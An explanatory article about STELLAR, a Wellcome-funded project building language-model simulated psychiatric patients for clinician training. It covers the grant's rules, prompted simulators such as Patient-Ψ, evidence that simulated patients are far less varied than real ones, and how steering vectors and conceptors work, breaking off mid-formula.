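# STELLAR: Wellcome-funded AI patient simulations for training mental health clinicians

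## The grant and the training problem it addresses

STELLAR is a research project that is building simulated patients for trainee mental health clinicians to interview. Each one is a language model (a computer program that writes text in reply to text) that answers the trainee's questions as a person with a psychiatric condition might. The team wants trainers to be able to choose each patient's symptoms and how strong they are. The Wellcome Trust, a British charitable foundation that funds health research, is paying $4 million for two years of this work at New York University (NYU), the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) and the Linguistic Data Consortium, a Penn centre for speech and language data.

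As of December 2026, the STELLAR project is a few months old, and nearly everything public about it is a plan. Wellcome had scheduled its decisions for March 2026, and Scheffler (2026), in *Virtual Patients, Real-World Training*, announced the grant for Penn's engineering school on 14 July. The 14 teams funded in the same round held an opening meeting online on 21 July. According to Neuromatch's *Kick-off Meeting*, the STELLAR team asked the others only for help with agreed standards for deciding when a simulated patient is faithful enough to rely on. Two years from that meeting is mid-2028, and the timetable in Neuromatch's *MEXA GenAI x MH Funded Cohort Support Program* also ends in 2028.

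### Who does what

João Sedoc, an assistant professor at NYU's Stern School of Business, leads the project. Wellcome's grant summary, *STELLAR*, lists eight grantholders, the most the programme allows. The division of labour below comes from the project's website, New York University's *AI-Powered Patient Symptom Simulations for Mental Health Clinician Training*.

| Grantholder | Base | Part in the project |
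|---|---|---|
| João Sedoc | NYU | Coordinates the project and develops the method for adjusting symptoms |
| Neville Ryant | Linguistic Data Consortium | Transcription, annotation and human ratings of the simulated patients |
| Raquel Gur | Penn, psychiatry | Psychiatric expertise; founded the study of young people whose interviews supply the symptoms |
| Sharath Chandra Guntuku | Penn, computer science | Patterns from social media, clinical validation, technical infrastructure |
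| Monica Calkins | Penn, psychiatry | Clinical data, surveys and focus groups |
| Tyler Moore | Penn, psychiatry | Statistical benchmarks for how closely the simulations match real patients |
| Sunghye Cho | University of Cincinnati | Speech features from the interview recordings; checks on automatic transcripts |
| Rachel Gordon | Filmmaker and former data scientist | Co-chairs the team that brings in people with experience of mental illness |

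Three other people are listed as collaborators. Mark Liberman is a linguist and the founding director of the Linguistic Data Consortium, Ruben Gur developed the cognitive tests that the youth study used, and Dominic Sisti works on the ethics of mental health care.

The grant summary lists two applications, clinical training and software testing. Some developers are writing programs that try to diagnose mental illness from a person's language, and a simulated patient that presents the same way every time could be used to test these programs.

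### What Wellcome will and will not pay for

Wellcome's *Generative AI for anxiety, depression and psychosis* describes the programme that funds STELLAR as fundamental research. Wellcome wants to know how generative AI (systems that produce text, speech or images) could improve the measurement or treatment of anxiety, depression and psychosis. Training clinicians serves those aims only indirectly. The software-testing half of STELLAR is arguably a closer fit, since the work Wellcome hoped to see included new ways of evaluating models for mental health measurement.

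Teams had to get through two rounds. The first was a four-month accelerator, run by Neuromatch for Wellcome, which offered workshops, help finding collaborators and some money for pilot studies, but not a grant. Neuromatch's *MEXA* counts 40 teams from 16 countries at that stage. Only those teams could apply, by 2 December 2025, for awards of up to £3 million lasting up to two years, and 14 succeeded. STELLAR's $4 million is at or near the maximum, at about $1.33 to the pound. Cardiff University's *New AI system to transform symptom measurement in psychosis research* (2026) reports a smaller award of £1.2 million for another project in the same round.

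Wellcome also required each team to have expertise in mental health research, generative AI and AI ethics, the last covering everything from building a model to deploying it. Each team also needed lived experience, meaning first-hand experience of anxiety, depression or psychosis. Wellcome wants people with this experience to be colleagues with a say in strategy and governance, and it does not accept a proposal that involves them only in testing the finished product. Gordon's position as a grantholder and co-chair meets that condition fairly directly. Scheffler adds that family members and carers will help to judge whether the simulations are realistic and whether they oversimplify or stereotype the people they portray.

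Wellcome will not fund any real-world deployment of generative AI under this programme. Teams may test their systems on consenting participants in controlled experiments, with ethical approval, but may not open them to the wider population during the award. Wellcome explicitly rules out both free use online and controlled use through a health system.

Wellcome bans "any" real-world application of STELLAR until the award ends. Until then, it cannot be used as the "scalable" platform Scheffler describes, or give trainees anywhere access to a wider range of patients than clinics can offer, as NYU envisions. The team can recruit trainee psychiatrists, obtain their consent and have them interview a simulated patient in a study, but a hospital cannot make the same interviews a routine part of its training, even under supervision. The ban probably also covers university courses, although a psychology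 department is not a health system and its students are not the general public.

The plans that NYU has published mostly fit inside this limit. They include what NYU calls an implementation readiness study, involving trainees, trainers and the tool, which can assess whether people are ready to use the tool without putting it into use. NYU also says that Sisti will guide the ethical framework for STELLAR's "clinical deployment", which must mean either a stage after the Wellcome funding or deployment in a looser sense than Wellcome's. NYU has also promised to release the code and the symptom settings under open-source licences. The limit appears to allow publishing components for other researchers, but not hosting a finished training platform that anyone can open in a browser. "Scalable" is therefore best read as a design goal that NYU cannot fully test under this grant.

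The same round also funds a simulator that Kids Help Phone, a Canadian charity that counsels young people by phone and text, is developing with Toronto Metropolitan University to train its own responders. Kids Help Phone's *Press Room* puts the Wellcome award at $3.2 million, presumably in Canadian dollars. Future of Good's *Kids Help Phone to develop GenAI crisis response training tool* reports that the developers will build the simulator on 750,000 anonymized transcripts of the charity's conversations with young people. It will simulate single text conversations of the kind the charity already handles, a narrower task than the diagnostic interviews with a speaking avatar that STELLAR aims to simulate. Its evaluation plan is more definite than STELLAR's. Wellcome's *Generative AI for Simulated Conversations* describes a second program that gives trainees feedback as they practise, and a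 study of the effect on responders' confidence, knowledge, skills and retention. Wellcome's summary of STELLAR mentions only testing by an experienced clinical team and states no measure of what trainees learn.

### How trainees practise now

The cheapest way to practise an interview is on a classmate. In *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training*, Lawrence, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2025) describe graduate students who take turns pretending to be therapy clients, often before any of them has met a real one. A healthy classmate rarely resembles the people the student will later treat, and Lawrence and colleagues think this is part of the reason skills from role-play carry over only partly to real work. They are not neutral, since three of the five work at Google and one at ReflexAI, which makes AI training simulations, and they argue for this kind of tool in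 the paper. However, their account of current practice largely agrees with what people outside the industry report.

Some programmes instead hire actors as standardized patients, who are trained to follow a script and present the same symptoms to every student. Medical schools across the world use them, but psychotherapy programmes have been slower to do so. *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision* (Kühne, Heinze and Weck, 2020) found that researchers had made little use of such role-plays to evaluate psychotherapy training and supervision.

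Actors cost more, although how much more depends on the comparison. *Cost-effectiveness of peer role play and standardized patients in undergraduate communication training* found that teaching with standardized patients cost 53.6% more than role-play between students, for comparable results. *Student self-reported communication skills, knowledge and confidence* reports that actors often cost twice as much as ordinary clinical placements, partly because a programme may have to pay both the actor and a clinical teacher for the same hours. Neither figure comes from psychiatry, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Standardization is also imperfect, since actors differ in style and skill. Lawrence and colleagues add that it isn't feasible to book an actor for an entire course of therapy, which may run for months.

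That leaves training with real patients, under a supervisor responsible for the trainee's work. The main expense is the supervisor. Live supervision, sometimes through an earpiece, requires two clinicians for every patient, and few services can afford it. More often the supervisor reviews a recording afterwards, which is slow, or relies on the trainee's own account of the session, which is unreliable because most therapists rate themselves well above average. Patients are affected too. Lawrence and colleagues cite research in which the first few clients of clinicians newly trained in a treatment did worse than later clients.

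A further drawback of training with real patients, and one that money does not easily fix, is that trainees meet only whoever comes through the door. UW Psychiatry's *Donor support for proposed Simulation Training Laboratory* gives this dependence on the right patient at the right moment as a reason for the University of Washington department to build its own AI simulator. An anxiety clinic sees patients with anxiety, and many services refer people with drug or alcohol problems elsewhere. Most services also offer a single level of care, so a trainee in an outpatient clinic may never interview someone ill enough for a hospital bed. Suicidal crises are uncommon in any one trainee's caseload, and a real crisis is a bad occasion for a first attempt.

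The surveys measuring these gaps are scattered, and not all of them concern rare disorders. In *A national survey of neuropsychiatry training experiences*, only 10% of the UK trainee psychiatrists who responded expected to receive enough training in neuropsychiatry (the psychiatric side of brain disease) by the time they qualified. Respondents named a shortage of training posts as one of the main obstacles. *Catatonia knowledge in medical practitioners from low-resource settings* surveyed practitioners in Uganda, Tanzania, Kenya, Ethiopia and elsewhere about catatonia, a syndrome in which a person may stop moving or speaking. Of these practitioners, 83.5% had seen a case at some time, but only 54.2% had seen one in the past year. They may find it harder to keep in practice than to see a first case.

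In the interviews for *Preparedness of the University of KwaZulu‐Natal Occupational Therapy Students*, one newly qualified South African therapist had trained mostly among people with acute psychosis, then found a workplace full of depression and anxiety, which the course had covered quickly. Another kept seeing drug-induced psychosis and could not confidently tell it from schizophrenia. Trainees miss different conditions depending on where they are placed, and some will miss the most common conditions in psychiatry.

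This is a decent argument for simulated patients whose symptoms a trainer can adjust, rather than a fixed set of rare cases. Scheffler gives the example of a trainee who interviews someone with mild anxiety and then someone whose anxiety overlaps with depression or psychosis. But combinations of symptoms that are rare in clinics will probably also be rare in recorded interviews, so developers will have the least material for the patients trainees most need to meet.

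A shortage of mental health workers underlies the training problem. WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025), which draws on a survey of 144 countries, reports a median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. According to WHO's *World mental health today*, low-income countries have just over one worker per 100,000 people, while high-income countries have more than 60.

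Wellcome's summary of STELLAR starts from this scarcity, which cheaper practice could plausibly ease. But simulated patients provide only practice, and funding for jobs is also scarce. Governments spend a median of 2% of their health budgets on mental health, a share unchanged since 2017, and in some low-income countries that comes to four US cents per person a year. That funds hardly any salaried posts for well-practised graduates to fill.

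### "Digital twins" and "patient symptom simulations"

When Wellcome made the award, STELLAR stood for "Steering-Vector Enhanced LLM Agents for Realistic Digital Twins in Mental Health", where LLM means large language model. Scheffler states that the simulations will be composites drawn from real-world data, not copies of individual patients, so "digital twin" does not have its usual meaning here.

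Engineers at NASA brought the term "digital twin" into use around 2010 for simulations that mirrored a particular flying vehicle throughout its working life. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a model of a specific real-world counterpart. Data from the counterpart keep updating the model, and people act on the model's predictions, which changes the counterpart and therefore the next round of data. This two-way exchange distinguishes a digital twin from an ordinary simulation. A model of one diabetic patient's metabolism would qualify if it took in readings from a glucose sensor and sent back advice on diet. Some models in psychiatry are closer to this definition. *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026) presents models fitted to the anatomy and activity of individual people's brains.

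STELLAR's patients have no real-life counterparts, so they can't be updated with a person's data or used to predict that person's future. Penn and NYU are not the only ones to use "digital twin" loosely. Tudor, Shargo and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications*, checked 149 studies that claimed to have made or evaluated a digital twin of a human being or part of one, and found that only 18 met the National Academies' definition. They consider the label misused for computer-generated patients in simulated drug trials and prefer to call those "virtual patient cohorts". *The Potential of Digital Twins in Stroke Care* also does not count generic population models as full twins.

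The choice of word matters for evidence. Anyone can check a twin against its original, for example by comparing a glucose level it predicted with the actual reading. A composite has no original, so researchers can only check whether it resembles patients of a certain kind and whether a group of composites varies as much as a group of real patients. These checks are harder and have no agreed pass mark, which is presumably why the team raised the question of standards in July. The label could also mislead people. A trainee who hears "twin" may take an invented answer for something a real patient said, and a family whose child gave a research interview might reasonably wonder whether a copy of that child is now answering students' questions.

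The team seems to be moving away from the term "digital twins". NYU's website now expands the acronym with "Realistic Patient Symptom Simulations" instead of "Realistic Digital Twins", and Neuromatch's main page on the programme also uses the new title. The old one remains in Wellcome's grant summary and in Neuromatch's *Funded teams & projects*. The new name is the better description. It is also more modest, because it mentions only symptoms and leaves open how much else about a person will be simulated.

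### Prompts and activations

A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats until the reply is complete. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers used in this calculation, and these normally don't change while people use the model.

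The prompt is the text the model starts from. In a chat program, it contains the conversation so far and, usually, instructions from the developer that the user does not see. The simplest way to make a simulated patient is to put a persona in the prompt. A persona is a written description of a person, such as a 34-year-old woman who has slept badly for a month and changes the subject when anyone asks about her drinking. The model then produces text that would plausibly follow from that description.

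A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, often several dozen, to produce the next token. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations, and the layer's calculations turn that list into the next one. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with every new sentence. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions are associated with recognisable qualities of the text, such as a gloomy tone. Steering means altering the activations along such directions while the model writes, without retraining it. STELLAR's team plans to steer with conceptors, matrices that keep the directions typical of a symptom and weaken the rest. NYU argues that conceptors allow continuous control of intensity, whereas a prompt relies on words like "mildly" and "severely".

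Researchers can prompt any model they can send text to, but to steer a model they must be able to read and change its inner workings, which in practice mostly means using one with downloadable weights.

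## Simulated patients made by prompting, and how they differ from real ones

STELLAR's team expects steering to give trainers finer control over symptoms than prompting does. But prompting is a serious alternative, since a number of prompted patients already exist and clinicians who try them often find them convincing. Their main weakness is noticeable only when researchers compare many of them.

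### One prompted patient, step by step

*Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) gives the complete prompt for a simulated patient that students of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) can practise on. CBT is a talking treatment that works on the thoughts and beliefs that keep a person's distress going.

The prompt first tells the model to imagine being a named patient who has attended therapy for several weeks. It then sets out the patient's history and a case formulation, the map of thoughts and beliefs that a CBT therapist draws up for each client. In an invented example, a man with a harsh father (relevant history) believes he is incompetent (core belief). He assumes that anyone who helps him will find this out (intermediate belief), so he works late to hide his mistakes (coping strategy). The prompt also describes one recent situation, in which his manager asks for a meeting, he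 thinks he is about to lose his job (automatic thought), feels anxious (emotion) and calls in sick (behaviour).

The prompt then lists behavioural rules. The model must reveal deeper concerns gradually, hesitate and pause as people do, stay consistent with the history, never mention the formulation outright and keep each reply to five sentences. One rule sets the patient's conversational style, which the trainee picks from six options. For example, a "reserved" patient gives short or evasive answers, and a "pleasing" one plays down symptoms and agrees with whatever the therapist suggests.

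When the conversation starts, the program adds the trainee's first question to the end of all this text and sends everything to the model, which writes a reply. The program then adds the reply and the trainee's next question to the text and sends it all again. The model has no other record of the session. If it invents a sister for the patient in its third reply, it can refer back to her in its tenth only because the third reply is in the text it receives each time.

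Nothing in this loop checks a reply against the persona, and the template has no field for the severity of each symptom. A trainer who wanted to make the same man slightly more depressed would have to reword his beliefs and hope that the replies shifted by the right amount.

Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 of these cases, taking ideas from summaries of real therapy transcripts. Most concern family, work, relationships or social life. None includes the belief "I don't deserve to live", and only two list suspicion among the emotions, so the set probably offers little practice with the psychotic patients that STELLAR also plans to simulate.

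Wang and colleagues asked 20 experienced practitioners and 13 trainees to talk to two Patient-Ψ patients and to two played by GPT-4 with only a general description of depression or anxiety. On a scale from −2 to 2, the practitioners favoured Patient-Ψ on realism by 1.3. Its lead was largest for conversational style (1.3) and smallest for unhelpful thoughts (0.6). The plain GPT-4 patients explained themselves too readily, and one practitioner compared the sessions to "doing therapy with a therapist". Much of the added realism seems to come from making the patient hold back. However, the plain version offered no choice of conversational styles, so participants could probably guess which system was new.

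### Rules from counsellors, and other designs

In Patient-Ψ, the developers fixed the rules in advance. *Roleplay-doh* (2024) presents a tool that lets an experienced counsellor shape a single patient without writing any prompt. The counsellor comments in ordinary language on the patient's behaviour, and the tool turns the comments into principles that go into the prompt alongside the persona. For example, if the counsellor says that the patient took advice too quickly, the tool might add a principle about resisting the first suggestion.

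Adding rules does not ensure that the model follows them. In early versions, the developers found that GPT-4 had trouble with the principles in 20% of its responses. It struggled with principles that had several parts, and it applied some in the wrong situations, such as one meant only for when the therapist is being encouraging.

*PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) brings together 16 published simulators in one program, with their original prompts. Seven work like Patient-Ψ, with one model and one prompt. Another eight, including Roleplay-doh, divide the work among several calls to a model, so that one call can write a reply and another can check it. The last, Eeyore, is a model retrained with expert guidance to portray depression. STELLAR intends to change a model's activations, which none of the 16 simulators does.

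Some of these designs also track the patient's state of mind. Sabour and colleagues extended Patient-Ψ so that the patient's estimated trust in the therapist determines how much the patient discloses. The new version also checks and rewrites each reply, as Roleplay-doh does. It scored 3.22 out of 5 for appropriate resistance, up from 2.44 for Patient-Ψ, but the cost of a session tripled to $0.15. CARS, a simulator that adjusts its resistance at every turn, scored 3.70. It can also end a session. When Sabour and colleagues paired it with a deliberately dismissive therapist, it left after an average of about five of the 15 turns.

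The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave these scores. Sabour and colleagues treat its realism ratings as illustrative only, because model judges have disagreed with experts about realism before. This happened in the benchmark PSI-Bench and in Wang and colleagues' study, where GPT-4 preferred the plain GPT-4 patients that practitioners had found less realistic. The simulators still behaved differently from one another, so developers can change a patient's manner considerably through prompts alone.

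### Comparing simulated patients with real people

These evaluations all judge one patient at a time, but a trainee who interviews ten simulated patients with depression also needs them to differ from one another, as real patients do. *The Average Patient* (2026), by researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University, is probably the most direct test of whether they do.

The researchers had 17 language models fill in eight questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general distress, physical symptoms, obsessions and compulsions, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. The main one is the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately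 severe and 20 or more as severe.

Each model completed each form 450 times. In 400 of these runs it played someone with one of the four severities, prompted by a single line such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression". Half of those prompts added a warning that such forms contain checks for exaggeration. In the other 50 runs it answered as an ordinary adult. The researchers compared the models' answers with those from eight groups of people, ranging in size from 154 university students to 82,339 adults. The PHQ-9 answers came from 41,714 adults in a US national health survey and 2,359 older people in rural China who were entering a depression treatment trial.

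People with worse depression report more symptoms, so the researchers matched each simulated form with forms from real people who had exactly the same total score, or nearly the same on the longer questionnaires. Two forms with the same total can still differ widely. One person may score 15 by reporting five symptoms nearly every day and the other four not at all. Another may reach the same score with six symptoms on more than half the days and three on several days. The differences between their answers to each item add up to at least 10 points.

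The researchers used this sum to measure variety and found that simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same totals, depending on the model and the questionnaire. The table gives the PHQ-9 results for totals of 15 to 24.

| PHQ-9 forms with totals of 15 to 24 | Real people | The 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between two forms with the same total | 7 to 8 points | 0.8 to 2.4 points |
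| "Not at all" answers | 10–15% | 0–4.5% |
| Forms reporting all of the first eight symptoms | 47–60% | 99–100% |
| Forms reporting thoughts of death or self-harm | 43% | 60–100% |

A typical simulated patient has moderate levels of every symptom, while a typical real patient has some symptoms severely and others not at all. Trainees who practised only on these simulated patients would rarely hear a plain "no" when they asked about a symptom. They would also seldom meet a very depressed person who has no thoughts of suicide, although more than half of the real people with depression this severe reported none.

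But simulated patients report symptoms less often than real people do when those symptoms don't fit the popular picture of a condition. On the questionnaire about physical symptoms, 76% of real respondents reported fainting spells, compared with 21% of simulated patients with the same total scores. Simulated patients also reported hoarding less often on the questionnaire about obsessions and compulsions.

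Some symptoms also tend to occur together in real people. Among people with the same PHQ-9 total, those who sleep badly are slightly more likely to be tired as well, and all 17 models showed a weaker link or none. The researchers scored how closely the links between symptoms in each set of answers matched those in the national survey. Samples of real people scored 0.53 to 0.77 and the models 0.13 to 0.61. Adding random changes to the models' answers, until they varied as much as people's, lowered the models' scores to between 0.01 and 0.12, so random variation makes simulated patients more varied but not realistic.

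Survey respondents are mostly not patients, but the models also differed from the Chinese trial participants, who were. These patients reported all nine symptoms even less often than Americans with the same totals (2.5% against 5.0%), and the models varied 3.2 to 8.2 times less than they did.

### People who fake symptoms do better

Perhaps anyone who imitates a patient falls back on a stereotype. Psychologists who study faking ask healthy people to feign an illness and compare their answers with those of real patients, and *The Average Patient* applies the same test to language models. It draws on a study in which university students rated 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Of the students, 69 had been injured, 46 had not been injured and answered honestly, and 39 had not been injured but pretended they had, on the promise of a tuition fee reduction they were not entitled to.

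The students who pretended to be injured answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference that could be due to chance. The 17 models, playing a genuinely injured student, gave that answer at most 37% as often. When told to fake an injury instead, 15 of the 17 models raised both their totals and their share of extreme answers, while the students who pretended raised neither.

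This is one small study of one kind of symptom, and the matching repeatedly reused the same few injured students, between 14 and 24 for each model. The gap is wide enough that a larger study would probably still find one, though its size could change. People can apparently make up a plausible mixture of symptoms without training, which suggests that actors might too, although the study didn't test any.

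### Why simulated patients come out alike

*The Average Patient* offers two explanations. The first is a limit from information theory, which measures variety in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and two bits cover four. Write X for the completed form, X_k for the answer to question k, Π for the persona and H for the amount of variety, or entropy. Then

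H(X) ≤ H(Π) + Σ H(X_k | Π)

where the sum runs over the questions. In words, completed forms can vary only as much as the personas do, plus whatever randomness there is in the answers once the persona is fixed.

A persona that specifies only one of four severities carries at most two bits of information. If a model always responded to the same persona in the same way, the program could produce only four different patients. Any difference between two "moderate" patients has to come from chance.

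The models' PHQ-9 answers are far from random. The average answer carried 0.29 to 0.73 bits, against 1.15 to 1.51 for people with the same totals. Over nine questions, this limits a model to the equivalent of about 6 to 97 equally likely forms per persona, compared with roughly 1,300 to 12,500 for real people. Fully random answers, with four options for each question, would give 18 bits, or 262,144 equally likely forms.

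The limit applies to any simulator, including a steered one. A single setting with four positions would carry no more information than a choice between four words. Nine such settings, one for each symptom, could carry up to 18 bits, so STELLAR's plan to adjust symptoms individually matters more here than how smoothly it can adjust each one.

The researchers' second explanation, which gives the paper its title, proposes that a model answers every question at the level typical of the named condition and severity. Every item on the PHQ-9 is a core symptom of depression, so the model would score every item 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. Nine answers of 2 make 18, well above the moderate band of 10 to 14. Real people with moderate depression stay within that band because they usually lack some symptoms altogether. The same rule gives 9 for mild depression and 27 for severe,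 each at the top of its band.

The results fit this fairly well. Median totals were 12, 17, 21 and 25 for the four severities, so mild patients scored even higher than predicted. The researchers also asked ten of the models questions one at a time and looked at the most likely answer. It matched the predicted level for 63 to 85% of questions, compared with 48 to 56% for people with the same totals.

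The label "mild depression" could reasonably mean a doctor's diagnosis, which usually requires a total score of at least 10. To check whether this explained the high scores, the researchers replaced the label with a description of only a mild effect on daily life. Both models they tested this way still scored above the mild band in at least 94% of forms. Warning the models against exaggeration helped more, reducing the typical model's share of forms above the band from 87% to 51%.

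### The same pattern in interviews

Because trainees will interview simulated patients rather than read their questionnaires, the researchers also ran interviews. An automated interviewer asked seven of the models a fixed set of questions about the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, and a different model rated each transcript. When the simulated patients were given only a severity, 97.5 to 100% of interviews showed all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. Among real people with the same total scores, 49 to 85% reported all eight.

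The researchers then gave five of the models the PHQ-9 answers of someone in the US survey as private background and told them never to recite the answers as a list. This restored half to two thirds of the variation in the original answers. Two interviews with the same total now differed by 3.3 to 4.9 points on average, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for simulated patients given only a severity level. Artificial answers drawn from a statistical model of the survey worked about as well, which could help developers who cannot put real patients' answers into a prompt.

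Five graduate students without clinical training read 64 of the transcripts and largely agreed with one another. Like the automated rater, they found all eight symptoms in all 14 interviews where the simulated patient was given only a severity level, so the uniformity was not just the rater's error.

Testing software on such patients can fail to distinguish a good diagnostic program from a useless one. The researchers scored their interviewer and rater together as a diagnostic program. Across patients given a real symptom profile, 18.8% of the eight symptoms were absent, and the program was right about which were present 96 to 98% of the time. A program that reported every symptom in every patient would have scored 81%. Among patients given only a severity level, almost no symptoms were absent, so that program would have scored just as well as the researchers' own.

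The program also placed 42 to 61% of simulated patients with a real profile in the correct severity band, but only 20 to 26% of those with a severity label. This gap is weak evidence about the program's accuracy, because the labeled patients presented as more severe than their labels. A developer who trusted the labels would wrongly attribute the errors to the program.

The researchers also built simple models to predict suicidal thoughts from the other eight PHQ-9 answers. Among people who scored 15 to 19 on those eight, the version trained on simulated patients predicted that 73% had suicidal thoughts, but the true rate was 38.5%. Adjusting the predictions with data from 1,000 real people mostly corrected this error.

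### Would better prompts or newer models fix it?

A one-line persona may be too thin to produce a realistic patient, so *The Average Patient* also tests seven of the models with a range of richer prompts, including two published sets of personas. TalkDep has 12 detailed descriptions, checked by clinicians, of people with different degrees of depression. CACTUS has intake forms for counselling clients, and the researchers used 400 of them. The table gives the median result for each prompt. In the last column, 0.5 means that a simple statistical test could not distinguish simulated forms from real ones with the same totals, and 1 means that it always could.

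| What the prompt contained | Variety, as % of real people's | "Not at all" answers (real: 9.9%) | Ease of telling from real forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 16% | 0.0% | 0.81 |
| Severity, and a reminder that people differ | 29% | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| Severity and a short biography | 23% | 0.0% | 0.80 |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% | 0.2% | 0.69 |
| Severity and five real answer sheets | 48% | 0.5% | 0.68 |
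| TalkDep persona | 41% | 0.0% | 0.86 |
| CACTUS intake form | 39% | 1.1% | 0.88 |
| CACTUS form with part of a case formulation | 37% | 1.2% | 0.91 |

Better prompts clearly increase variety, but none of these brought it to even half the human level in the typical model. The information limit cannot be the whole reason, because the models' answers did not reflect much of the information in the intake forms. Four hundred different intake forms carry up to 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently, yet across all 17 models only 43 to 68% of the resulting forms were distinct, compared with 97 to 98% for real people with the same totals.

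The last row is relevant to Patient-Ψ, whose patients are built around a case formulation. The researchers did not test Patient-Ψ itself, and the formulation they used had only an automatic thought and some habits of distorted thinking, without core beliefs or coping strategies. They also did not run TalkDep and CACTUS with their original conversation software, which might draw more out of the same personas. They did interview the 12 TalkDep patients, and the ratings put them in nearly the intended order of severity. However, these patients still varied 1.6 to 2.2 times less than patients with a real symptom profile.

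Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1 varied less than its two smaller versions, but GPT-4o varied more than its one smaller version. Letting models reason before answering raised the share of PHQ-9 totals in the right band from about half to between 87 and 99% in three of the four models tested this way. But in all four, at least 87% of forms with totals of 15 to 24 still reported all nine symptoms, a larger share than among real patients.

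The 17 models do not include Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra or the strongest models of late 2026. Eight are from OpenAI, the latest being GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and three are versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. The others are Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3, Kimi K2.5, Mistral Large 3 and Phi-4. A newer model might make much better use of a detailed persona, and results from older models can't rule that out. It is less clear why a newer model would do better when the prompt says only "moderate depression", since GPT-5.2 was the least varied of the 17 on the PHQ-9.

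*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to play patients from 30 real psychiatric case records. In one version, the model received the raw record. In the other, it received a profile that listed each fact with a rule for when to reveal it, from facts the patient would volunteer to sensitive ones the patient would at first withhold. Two psychology experts, who did not know which version they were interviewing, rated the profile version 4.50 out of 5 for quality on average and the raw-record version 3.83. They noted excessive disclosure in 3 of the 30 interviews with the profile version, compared with 11 for the raw-record version. These results suggest that careful prompting can prevent much of the over-eager talk that practitioners disliked in 2024. But the ratings are again of individual patients, and a set of patients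 who each seem real may still be too alike.

The most successful remedy in *The Average Patient* was to give the model a real person's symptoms, which is itself a form of prompting. This weakens the case that steering must replace prompting. A fairer test of STELLAR should also compare its patients with ones prompted with a full symptom profile, a much stronger baseline than patients prompted only with the word "moderate".

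Even with such a profile, a third to a half of the variation is still missing, partly because the models tended to make mild symptoms sound worse. They could convey which symptoms a patient had, but when a profile listed a symptom as present on "several days", the graduate students rated it as more frequent in 75% of cases, and the automated rater did so in 91%. If steering can adjust intensity by degrees, it has the most room to improve on a prompt with these mild symptoms.

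## How a conceptor steers a language model

The simplest way to steer a language model is to add the same list of numbers to its activations at every token. This list is a steering vector. To make one for depression, researchers write pairs of contrasting sentences and run each sentence through the model. A typical pair is "Nothing interests me" and "Everything interests me", from Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, whose authors include five of STELLAR's eight grantholders. The researchers record the activations at one layer, average them separately for the depressed and the healthy sentences, and subtract the healthy average from the depressed one. The difference is the steering vector, v. While the model writes, a program changes each activation z at that layer to

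z' = z + βv

where β sets the strength. Doubling β doubles the push, and a negative β pushes towards healthy language.

Researchers differ on where to take the recordings. The standard method, according to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), uses the activation at the last token of each input. Others average the activations over all tokens in the model's reply. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that early steering vectors often came from hand-written prompts or multiple-choice answers, which limited how well they worked in open-ended text. That limit is relevant to interviews, which are open-ended.

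A steering vector also reduces hundreds of sentences to the difference between two averages. Suppose activations had only two numbers, one for poor sleep and one for guilt. If half of the depressed sentences were at (2, 0), the other half at (0, 2) and the healthy ones at (0, 0), the steering vector would be (1, 1). It would push every simulated patient equally towards poor sleep and guilt, although no sentence combined them. Prompted patients already tend to have every symptom at the same moderate level, and a vector like this could make that worse. The problem applies mainly to using one vector per condition, since a developer could make a separate vector for each symptom.

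Another remedy is to represent a concept by several directions. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* does this for concepts with many possible values and steers by sampling points from the space those directions span. Conceptors also use several directions, but weight each one.

### From adding to filtering

A conceptor is a square matrix, C, by which a program multiplies an activation. To fit one, researchers stack N activations, each a list of d numbers, as the rows of a table X. They then compute

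R = (1/N) XᵀX

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

R records how large the activations are in each direction and which of their numbers rise and fall together. I is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged, and α is the aperture, a setting the researchers choose.

R has d perpendicular directions of its own, called eigenvectors. Each has a strength σ, the average squared size of the activations along it. C has the same directions, and along each of them it multiplies an activation by

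σ / (σ + α⁻²)

This multiplier, or gate, is always between 0 and 1. The conceptor leaves an activation almost unchanged along directions in which the training activations are large, and shrinks it along the others.

In a simplified example, a model's activations have two numbers, one for low mood and one for worry. A set of depressed sentences gives R = diag(4, 0.25), which means a strength of 4 for low mood, 0.25 for worry and no link between them. With α = 1, the gates are 4/5 = 0.8 for low mood and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for worry. Directions in real models rarely have such clear meanings, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues warn that some may reflect the topic or wording of the training sentences.

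The formula for C solves a fitting problem. Of all possible matrices, C is the one that minimises

(average of ‖x − Cx‖²) + α⁻²‖C‖²

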